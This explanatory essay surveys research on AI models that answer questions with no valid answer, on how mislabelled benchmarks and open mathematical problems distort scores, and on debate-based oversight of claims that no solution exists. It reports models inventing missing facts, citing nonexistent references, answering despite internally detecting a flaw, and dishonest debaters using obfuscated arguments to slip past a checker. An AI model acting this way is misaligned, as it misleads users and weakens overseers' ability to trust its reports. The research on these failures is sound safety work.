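| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

Grok 3 improved most with the cautious prompt but became less accurate on the unaltered questions. The other four models lost only one percentage point on average.

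Some of the "wrong" choices may be defensible, because medical exams often ask for the most appropriate next step, and the second-best step may still be reasonable once the best is removed. Handler and colleagues don't report having clinicians check that the remaining options were all wrong. But defensible choices could explain only part of the result. If a fifth of the altered MedQA questions still had an acceptable option and GPT-5.4 chose it every time, the model would still have picked a wrong option on 55% of the others.

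The study used different questions for its altered and unaltered sets, so it can't show whether a model that knows the answer notices when it is missing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used each question in both forms. It warned models that there might be no valid option and deducted a point for choosing an invalid one. The models still chose an invalid option on 9.9% to 52.2% of the altered questions. Even on questions that a model had consistently solved in their original form, the rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 12.8% for GPT-5-mini and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. A second correct option could explain a few of these cases, but Gema and colleagues found more than one correct option in only about 1.5% of MMLU questions.

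A likely explanation is that a model only has to rank the correct option above the others when it is present, but has to reject every option separately when it is missing. If the model rejects each wrong option 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it rejects all of them 73% of the time when there are three and 66% of the time when there are four. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) supports this explanation. Models did much better at choosing among options than at judging each one separately as true or false. Their accuracy on the separate judgements was close to their accuracy when they had to produce the answer themselves.

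Newer models still answer questions that have no valid answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct answers and told eleven models that they could reply "none". The share of questions they answered anyway ranged from 12% to 97.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best across several benchmarks, but its rate of false answers ranged from 17% on the reading test QuALITY to 54% on a medical test with images.

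The same paper shows why removing the source text is a less reliable way to make a question unanswerable. On RACE, a reading test with four options per question, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right option for 67% of the questions without seeing the passages, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The options and general knowledge evidently gave it enough information to answer many of the questions.

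### Reasoning training and abstention

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets and tested 20 models, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their main measure was recall, the share of questions labelled unanswerable on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly 100% on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, which leaves out details of medical cases. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than smaller ones.

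In the best-known result, reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average. This result comes from comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Each pair shares an underlying model, so differences in size or earlier training cannot explain the drop. Abstention also got worse on maths and science questions, which the extra training emphasised. Letting s1.1 reason longer made its answers more accurate but left its abstention the same or worse.

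Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning training always has this effect, and in the SAT experiments the reasoning models were much better at recognising formulas with no solution. The training may make a model better at finding contradictions but less likely to stop when a premise is missing. An incomplete word problem can also lead a model to make up the missing number, while a formula has no missing information to fill in.

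### Models that detect the flaw and answer anyway

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this in five small reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. They gave the models competition problems that edits had made unanswerable, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they invented what was missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or kept reasoning until reaching the length limit.

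Liu and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers interrupted the models and asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models often gave a correct explanation.

Both findings have other possible explanations. A probe may detect the odd wording that an edit leaves behind, even if the model has not recognised that the answer is gone. And asking a model to explain why a problem is unanswerable tells it the verdict. Making the same request about sound problems would show how often models invent a flaw.

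An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence that the models could have abstained more often. They monitored the internal signal and prompted the model to reconsider when the signal became strong enough. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%.

Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested six models on the ReliableMath problems, including Gemma 4 31B, the newest of the six. On unsolvable problems in English, Gemma's written verdict agreed with the probe's prediction 27% of the time under a standard prompt, and 76% when the prompt included the option of declaring a problem unsolvable. Much of the apparent gap between what a model detects and what it writes may therefore arise because the model responds as if it has to answer. The new prompt also led models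 to reject some solvable problems, and the multilingual models did so more often in French and Greek than in English.

They also found that Gemma's verdicts agreed with the probe slightly less often in English than in Greek (61.2% against 62.6%), although it solved more problems in English. False labels could contribute to this gap, because the researchers trained the probe on ReliableMath's labels, and a model that correctly solves a mislabelled problem may therefore appear to contradict its internal belief. But if 5% of the unsolvable labels were false, the mislabelled problems would make up only 3.9% of the test. Gemma's accuracy on solvable problems is about five points higher in English than in Greek, so the false labels would lower agreement by only about 0.2 points more in English.

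### "No" and "unknown"

Most abstention tests accept either "none exists" or "none known". *ClosureBench* (2026) separates the two by varying whether a set of records is complete. If a complete timetable lists no flight on Sunday, there is no Sunday flight, but a partial timetable leaves the question open. Each scenario has three variants, and the strictest score requires correct answers to all three. Two simple baselines reached 70% and 90% accuracy overall but did not get all three variants right in any core scenario. Several models replied "unknown" even when the records were complete.

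*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) found the opposite tendency in three models under a simple prompt. The models treated incomplete evidence as proof of absence more often than they failed to accept complete evidence. Explicit rules about when the evidence is complete improved their accuracy. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so a supervisor can't correct for it by always reading "no" as "unknown" or the reverse.

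### How false labels change the scores

Most of the tests of abstention take the answer key as correct. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the no-answer labels is false. If a model abstains on a share $r$ of the truly unanswerable questions and a share $a$ of the mislabelled ones, its measured abstention rate is

$$R = (1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon a$$

With 8% false labels, the rate that Asai and Choi found in Natural Questions, this gives the following scores for four imaginary models.

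| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on mislabelled questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Accurate | 99% | 5% | 91.5% |
| Too cautious | 95% | 90% | 94.6% |

The "too cautious" model beats both the accurate model and the perfect one. Including questions with known answers exposes a model that always abstains, but it may not expose this one. Annotators tend to miss answers that are hard to find, so the questions they label answerable have, on average, answers that are easier to find. A model that abstains only on the hard questions would lose few points on these.

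False labels matter less when scores are far from the maximum. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the edited competition problems. If 8% of the labels were false, its abstention rate on the problems that really are unanswerable would be between 50% and 59%, depending on how many of the mislabelled ones it abstained on.

Comparisons between models are also fairly robust. Two models that are equally good on the truly unanswerable questions can differ in score by at most $\varepsilon$, and they differ by that much only if one abstains on every mislabelled question and the other on none. If the 24% drop in AbstentionBench is in percentage points, false labels could explain all of it only if at least 24% of the labels were false. If the drop is relative, for example from 60% to 46%, at least 14% would have to be false. The rate in SQuAD 2.0, which is part of the benchmark, is about 7% according to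 the audits of that dataset.

Scope is a bigger problem. SQuAD 2.0 counts a question as unanswerable if the given paragraph doesn't answer it, so a model that correctly names the discoverer of the plague bacterium fails. AbstentionBench also includes questions about current facts from FreshQA, and counts them as unanswerable if the answer changed after the models' training data ended, though a model with web access could find the valid answers. In Natural Questions, the share of false labels rises to 34% if answers from anywhere on the web count. At that rate, a measured score of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 30% to 82%.

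Errors in grading the replies may matter as much as errors in the labels. AbstentionBench's grader was right 88% of the time. If it errs equally often in both directions, a perfect model would score 88%, and real differences between models would shrink by about a quarter. Such errors would hide a drop in reasoning models' scores, and could create one only if the grader is less accurate on those models' long replies. Kirichenko and colleagues checked the grader on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models.

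### How false labels affect training

A developer who trains a model on no-answer items usually rewards it for matching the key. Suppose that a model can't tell the questions of some type apart, that the key says "no answer" for a share $q$ of them, and that the model's answer to any other has a probability $p$ of being right. With one point for each match, it earns $(1-q)p$ on average by answering and $q$ by abstaining. Abstaining pays if

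$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

This condition is the same whether the labels are true or false, because the reward depends only on the key.

False labels on 8% of answerable questions do little harm if they are spread evenly, because they make abstaining worthwhile only for questions that the model would get right less than 9% of the time. But false labels tend to cluster where annotators have trouble, such as on answers in tables or in unexpected wording. If annotators missed more than half the answers of one recognisable type, training would teach even a perfect model to refuse those questions.

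*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example of how such a refusal can be mistaken for a success. After abstention training, a model replied "I don't know" to a question about what the monitor on a vaccine vial indicates. The paper presents this as a correct abstention because the question is underspecified, but the answer key lists a correct option, so either the key or the paper's verdict must be wrong.

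Leaving out no-answer items has the opposite effect. If $q$ is zero, abstaining never earns credit, so any guess that might be right is better. This may partly explain the drop in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and instruction following. The researchers suspect that such a clear-cut reward makes models worse at handling uncertain questions.

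Developers could reward an abstention only when the model gives a correct reason for it. Liu and colleagues scored reasons separately and found that Qwen3-14B abstained on 54% of the unanswerable problems, but abstained and gave the right reason on only 48%. Requiring a correct reason would help with mislabelled items only if the grader checks whether the stated flaw is real. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations in that study. If a problem labelled unanswerable does have an answer, its reference explanation describes a flaw that does not exist, and a model that repeats the explanation would still earn the reward.

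## Unsolved problems whose status later changed

Researchers sometimes search for an answer for decades, list the problem as open, and only later learn whether one exists. These cases show how reliable it is to label a question unanswerable because a long search failed. Several test builders now use open problems as questions, so they have to grade replies without an answer key.

### UQ: questions that nobody on Stack Exchange had answered

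In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and upvotes, and had no answers at all. Language models then removed questions that looked easy, vague or subjective, and people chose the final 500. Most are about science, but some ask for the title of a half-remembered novel.

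Nie and colleagues tried to exclude questions that have no answer. A model, o4-mini, judged three times whether each question was logically sound and solvable in principle, and a single "no" removed it. But the model had to judge that an answer existed without having one to show. The graders also reject the reply that a question is an open problem, so if a question with no answer got through the filter, a model that abstained on it would fail.

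Nie and colleagues used the model o3 to grade answers without a key, in three checks. First, they had it infer the question from the answer and compare the result with the original question. Then they used it to look for factual and logical errors, and finally to assess whether the answer was correct and complete. They ran each check three times and rejected an answer if it failed even once.

Nie and colleagues measured such graders on 500 answers to exam questions with known solutions. The published rates imply that 65 of the answers were right. The most precise grader, which combined two models, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right. Its accuracy was 85.4%, but a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 87%. They therefore use these graders only to filter answers before people check them.

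The best model in the study, o3-pro, passed the filter on 75 of the 500 questions (15%). Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. By 22 September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these and accepted 10. Many of the rejected answers cited references that do not exist. Nie and colleagues point out that it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right. The checkers therefore got through the wrong answers faster, which is partly why the 10 are a minimum.

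So at least 2% of the questions had an answer that a 2025 model could find, although all had gone unanswered for two years or more. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a model with web access might quickly answer some of the questions, and that others may have been unsolved only because few people had tried, which is possible even for a question with hundreds of views.

### HorizonMath: problems that an explicit object would settle

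HorizonMath, which first appeared in March 2026, avoids most of the grading problem by asking only for answers that a program can check. In the revised paper, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe 113 problems, of which 103 were unsolved and 10 have known solutions for comparison. They criticise UQ for its ambiguous questions, unreliable graders and dependence on volunteers.

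The program checks three kinds of items. Some ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and the program compares the formula's value with that decimal to as many as 20 digits. Others ask for an object that beats the best published one. The rest ask for an object that nobody has found, and the program tests whether the submitted object has every required property.

One of the missing objects is a set of three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10×10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. A program can check three proposed squares almost instantly, but nobody knows whether such a set exists. If it doesn't, every submission will fail.

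Experts have been wrong about this kind of problem before. In 1782 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no two orthogonal Latin squares exist for orders 6, 10, 14 and so on. Gaston Tarry confirmed this for order 6 around 1900 by checking the cases by hand. In 1959 E. T. Parker found a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, a pair of order 10.

The other two kinds of item can also lack a valid answer. In one, the task is to find seven rows of six increasing whole numbers, each row starting at 0, such that no difference between two numbers in a row appears anywhere else in the table. The largest number in the best published table is 112, and a valid answer must lower it to 111 or less. Each row has 15 differences, so the table has 105 different ones, and its largest number must be at least 105. This rules out 104 but doesn't settle whether 111 is possible. In the other, an integral may have no exact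 formula in the functions that the benchmark allows.

Wang and colleagues score only explicit objects and leave proofs to future work. A model that proved the three Latin squares don't exist would therefore get no credit, even though the proof would settle the problem. The highest possible score is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 103 items have a valid answer.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%), including six of the unsolved ones. Domain experts confirmed all six. One is an integral from a 2024 physics paper, which gave no exact formula for its value of about 1.77425. The models found

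$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This matches the integral to 140 digits, and the paper also includes a derivation. Perhaps nobody had tried very hard to find the formula, since its absence from one paper is the only failed search on record.

A numerical match alone would have been too weak a test. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 50 answers that had the right value but broke the rules, which forbid methods such as numerical integration. A language model checks for these violations, but it can miss some and flag answers that follow the rules.

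### How long a problem stays open

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a database of more than 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools then helped move about 100 more to "solved", mostly by finding solutions in the existing literature. The web page *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the database and shows the resolved share rising from 35.5% to 47.2%. Its dates are when the database was updated, which may be long after a problem was solved.

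Some "no known answer" labels that later changed were wrong from the start because a solution was already in print, while others were correct until someone solved the problem. An auditor who counts changed labels would need to separate these cases, because a better literature search prevents only the first kind of error.

Solutions to open problems have recently become much more common. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. As of 2 December 2026, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The 32 were resolved during a wave of AI results, which included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November by Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models.

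If a test builder had used those 100 problems in June 2026 and labeled each one "no known answer", 32% of the labels would have been out of date by December, even if all of them were true in June. That is four times the share of false labels that Asai and Choi found in Natural Questions, where annotators had overlooked answers on the page. A grader still using the June labels would mark a model wrong for giving a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

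The consequences are different for a label with the stronger wording "no answer exists". If an item asks for a counterexample to a conjecture, a proof of the conjecture confirms the label and a counterexample refutes it. djbinder found that among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for OpenAI's October release, in which 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

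Such a label would probably turn out to be false more than a fifth of the time, because Leech and colleagues count a result as a general proof whether it proves or disproves a universal statement. Even at a fifth, a builder who treated every long-standing conjecture as true would have mislabeled many of them.

Some of those labels would have been based on decades of failed searches. The unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, had been open since 1946. OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique behind it to disprove another major conjecture. Labels based on failed searches can therefore be wrong at the same time, since the searches may all have lacked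 the same idea.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026. Checking such a counterexample takes far less effort than finding it, because a reader only has to compute one determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point.

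None of these figures measures how often open problems in general are resolved. The most-mentioned problems attract the most effort, from people and from AI companies. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it was given, or 9%, and Leech and colleagues note that some of these results settle only special cases. The solved problems were also the ones within reach of current methods, so they can't show how many of the remaining problems have the kind of answer people are looking for. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents its own set of open problems as a partial remedy, because successes can be counted as a share of a list chosen in advance.

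### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In the autumn of 2026, AI-generated work produced a faster method for multiplying matrices, and then a proof that no substantially faster method exists. The usual way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Anyone can check this by expanding the seven products. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations, because $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$. Showing that six multiplications are too few required a separate proof, which Shmuel Winograd gave in 1971.

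The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ that algorithms for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices can get arbitrarily close to. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how decades of work had brought the best known upper bound on $\omega$ down to about 2.371 by 2024. Since the product has $n^2$ entries, $\omega$ cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The best lower bounds on the number of operations were constant multiples of $n^2$, such as $2.5n^2$, which don't affect the exponent.

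On 2 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Rafael Pass then gave an independent constructive proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had also appeared by 27 October.

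Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument can't give a value below 9/4. Maier stresses that this barrier applies to one method. The barrier left open whether a different method could reach 2.

On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4 over every field. The two results make claims of different forms. For every $\varepsilon > 0$:

$$\begin{aligned}
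\omega \le 9/4 &: \text{ some algorithm takes } O(n^{9/4+\varepsilon}) \text{ operations}\\
\omega \ge 9/4 &: \text{ no algorithm takes } O(n^{9/4-\varepsilon}) \text{ operations}
\end{aligned}$$

An algorithm is a witness for the first claim, but running it isn't enough to check it, because the claim covers matrices of every size. The second claim is about all possible algorithms, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. A separate theorem shows that these networks can't become that small, which contradicts the assumption.

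The table shows what this did to three questions of the form "Is there an algorithm with this exponent?"

| Exponent | Before late September 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.3 | None known | Yes |
| 2.2 | None known, though many expected one | Proved impossible |

For decades, people looked for better algorithms and got no further than 2.371, so the evidence about 2.3 and 2.2 was the same. An algorithm existed for 2.3 but not for 2.2, and nobody could have worked that out from the length of the failed search.

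Expert opinion did not help either, because most experts expected algorithms for both problems. Researchers made the opposite error with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as many had assumed that no subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists.

The non-existence proof came 53 days after the algorithm, but that gap does not measure how much harder the proof was. OpenAI has not published how much effort went into each, and the October result supplied a specific number to aim for. In other cases, finding the witness took longest. For decades, mathematicians could prove statements about the Jacobian conjecture, but nobody had a counterexample.

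Checking the two results may now be about equally easy, because OpenAI also formalised the value 9/4 in Lean. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel only needs to run the check and read the theorem's short statement. The statement covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, but not those that divide. According to Maier, Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

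### What a no-answer label should record

An answer key that lists only "no valid answer" would treat the 2.2 and 2.3 questions alike. Keys need at least the following grades.

| Basis for the label | Wording in the key | What would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proof | No answer exists | An error in the proof, or a wider scope |
| A proof with an unproved assumption | None exists if the assumption holds | The same, or a refutation of the assumption, which removes the support |
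| A conjecture | Experts expect none | A witness |
| A failed search | None known on this date | A witness |

For the last three grades, the best reply is that the question is open, but a correct new answer should always count. If the answer key has a date, a grader who sees an unexpected answer knows to check work published after that date.

The 6 October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 238 problems as open, 243 as open with special cases solved, 11 as open with a disputed claim, 6 as having a solution under review and 2 as having a conditional rank. A test question about a solved special case has an answer even though the general problem is open. ProofAtlas distinguishes the date of the list from the date someone last reviewed a problem's status, but only 148 of the 500 entries have separately dated notes.

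A date is of limited use without a description of the search. TREC's phrase "no known correct answer in the document set" at least specified where people had looked. Epoch AI asks the contributors of *FrontierMath*'s open problems to estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried each one, and the estimates range from 2–4 to 50–100. Two "open" problems can therefore have received very different amounts of work. For a search by AI, the record should include the model, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

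It should also include how often the same search succeeds when an answer does exist. That rate depends heavily on which problems are used to measure it. On HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved seven of the ten problems that already had solutions. If it were equally good at the unsolved ones, a single failure would lower the probability that an answer exists from 50% to 23%, by the same calculation as for human annotators. But it solved only six of the 103 unsolved problems. If half of those have a valid answer, its success rate on them is about 12%, and a failure lowers the probability only to 47%.

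A builder could get a better estimate by testing an older model on recently solved problems whose solutions it has not seen. The 32 problems in djbinder's count would suit this, although they too turned out to be solvable.

Methods for comparing candidate answers can't replace such a record. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a proposed solution by how much it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time, compared with 67% when the same model judged the solutions directly. But each set of nine model-written solutions in the test included four correct ones. If a problem has no valid answer, the method will still rank a wrong answer first.

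## Overseeing claims of non-existence that humans cannot check

An AI system asked to solve a problem may reply that the problem has no solution, and one asked to review a long program may reply that the program has no errors. Both replies are claims of non-existence. Searching for a counterexample could take longer than the original task or require skills that no person has. A lack of objections is weak evidence for such a claim unless someone capable of finding a counterexample has looked for one.

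### Rewards for reporting that a task is impossible

Suppose a developer trains a system by giving it 1 point for an answer that passes the supervisor's check and $r$ points for a report of impossibility that nobody refutes. On an impossible task, an invented answer passes the check with probability $f$, so an honest report earns more points on average only if $r > f$. On a solvable task, honest work produces a valid answer with probability $p$, so working earns more on average than giving up and reporting impossibility only if $p > r$.

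If $r$ is zero, any invented answer that might be accepted is worth submitting. If $r$ is 0.2, the system gains by giving up on every solvable task where its chance of success is below 20%. Lowering $r$ to just above $f$ would be best, but the developer rarely knows how often invented answers are accepted.

An opponent who searches for counterexamples can reduce the reward for falsely reporting that a task is impossible. If a report of impossibility earns $r$ unless it is refuted, and the opponent refutes false reports with probability $d$, giving up on a solvable task earns $r(1-d)$ on average. With $r = 0.2$ and $d = 60\%$ that is 0.08, so the system now gains by working on any task where its chance of success is above 8%. But the opponent can refute a false report only by finding a solution, and on the hardest tasks it may be no better at that than the system it is checking.

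In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that judges reward a system for admitting ignorance only if it can show that the ignorance is justified. In their example, two systems disagree about who will win a game and have only 100 moves to settle it. One says the game is too long to resolve in 100 moves. The two systems then play, and the other refutes this claim by winning within the limit. This tests the claim "we can't settle this here", which is weaker than "no winning strategy exists".

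They also warn that a supervisor would easily notice systems that pleaded ignorance all the time, but might miss a system that gave a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

### Debate about a single claim

In the debate that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. During training, the judge's verdicts are the reward. Afterwards, people can use the system's answers without holding a debate.

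Debate suits claims of non-existence because the judge doesn't have to search for a counterexample. If one side says that no object has a certain property, the other names a possible counterexample and the judge checks only that one. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the two sides debate where to go on holiday. One side says Alaska, which amounts to claiming that no better destination exists, and the other says Bali. The first side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the last point in dispute, not every possible destination.

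In symbols, a debate with one statement from each side settles questions of the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y : H(q, x, y)$$

where $q$ is the question, $x$ and $y$ are the two statements, and $H$ is the judge's verdict. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If both sides play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE.

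Some false claims have no single counterexample. For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000, but if one side claims 169, its opponent can't refute the claim by naming a prime. The opponent can instead ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those counts must also be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks for counts for each half of that range. After about ten halvings, the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

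Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The debate proposal of Irving and colleagues works only if exposing a lie is easier than telling one, which is doubtful for claims of non-existence. Saying that a problem has no solution takes little effort, but refuting that claim when it is false means solving the problem. In the Pythagorean triples problem, a debater could have falsely claimed in one sentence that the numbers up to 7,824 have no valid colouring, and an honest opponent would have had to find one.

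### When an opponent's silence is evidence

If the opponent offers no counterexample, the judge has to decide how strongly that supports the claim that no solution exists. Suppose half of all "no solution" claims are false. If the opponent finds 90% of the existing counterexamples, 9% of the claims it leaves unchallenged are false. That share rises to 41% if it finds only 30% of them, and stays at 50% if it never finds any. The same formula applies to annotators who search a page, and in both cases misses can be correlated. A second copy of the same model, for example, is likely to overlook the same things as the first.

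*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) measured how informative a checker's acceptance is. One model answered exam questions, and a second could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first had never changed. GPQA Diamond is the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test covering many subjects.

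| Test | Answering model | Checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted a right answer about 4.5 times as often as a wrong one, so its acceptance was useful evidence. On the harder test, it accepted wrong answers at a slightly higher rate than right ones, though chance could explain the difference, so its acceptance was not useful evidence there. A checker's reliability can therefore depend on the set of questions, and its tone in the dialogue might not reveal whether its acceptance is informative.

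An opponent's ability to find flaws can also decline during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest and lose this ability because there are no flaws to find, after which a system that starts lying again can win. Opponents would then be silent most often when they were least able to object.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

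A system that claims non-existence can also argue for it. The judge can't check a long argument in full, so the opponent has to name a faulty step. But an opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

For example, a simple test can prove that a number is not prime without revealing a factor. If $N$ is an odd prime, $2^{N-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $N$. For $N = 15$, $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The test is also quick for numbers with thousands of digits, whose factors can be far harder to find.

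Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime and divides the claim into 100 parts, each stating that one range contains no factor of $N$. The opponent knows from the test that at least one part is false. But the rules require it to choose a part to dispute, and finding a false one may require factoring $N$. It will probably choose a range that contains no factor and lose.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it in debates between people. The judge can't solve it by always siding with whoever presents the argument, because obfuscated arguments would then win as well as sound ones. Always siding with the opponent would defeat every sound argument that is too long to check.

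In this example, the opponent could show the judge the remainder test instead of disputing a range. Other false claims may have no such shortcut.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by requiring one side to write out every step. In one version of their method, the opponent then points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the opponent doesn't point to any step, people trust the output.

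The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Every step is written down, so an honest opponent can repeat each one and find any mistake. If the opponent reports no mistake, that is therefore good evidence that there is none, provided that training has produced an opponent that checks the steps and reports what it finds.

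For the Pythagorean triples problem, the method would have one system produce the 200-terabyte proof and another search it for an invalid line. A person would check at most one line. They would still rely on the second system to search the whole proof, but would no longer rely on the first to be honest.

Human judgement is often inconsistent, so another version of the method uses probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a system reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one for flawed methods. It estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent disputes the estimate, raters look at the study, and the system wins if their verdicts are close enough to what it estimated.

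This version works only if small errors in these estimates don't change the final result too much. Even when an error of one percentage point in every estimate can shift the result by at most one point, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it has to measure the raters' opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. The protocol's constants are convenient for the proof, but a practical system would need far smaller ones.

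The bigger limitation is that there has to be a complete argument that people could check step by step if they had enough time. A report that a problem has no solution qualifies only if the system has a certificate of non-existence, however long. If the system has searched and found nothing, the written record proves only that the search took place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when no complete argument is short enough to write out.

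### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to having the debaters examine only part of an argument, but changes what the opponent has to do. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one of the smaller claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way.

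In the example with 100 ranges, the estimator knows that $N$ is not prime but doesn't know where its factors are. If just one range contains a factor, the estimator can give every range a 99% probability of being empty. These probabilities imply one range with a factor on average, so they don't support the prover's conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the probabilities is clearly wrong. It can't do this if it doesn't know where the factor is either, so an obfuscated argument now counts against the side that presents it.

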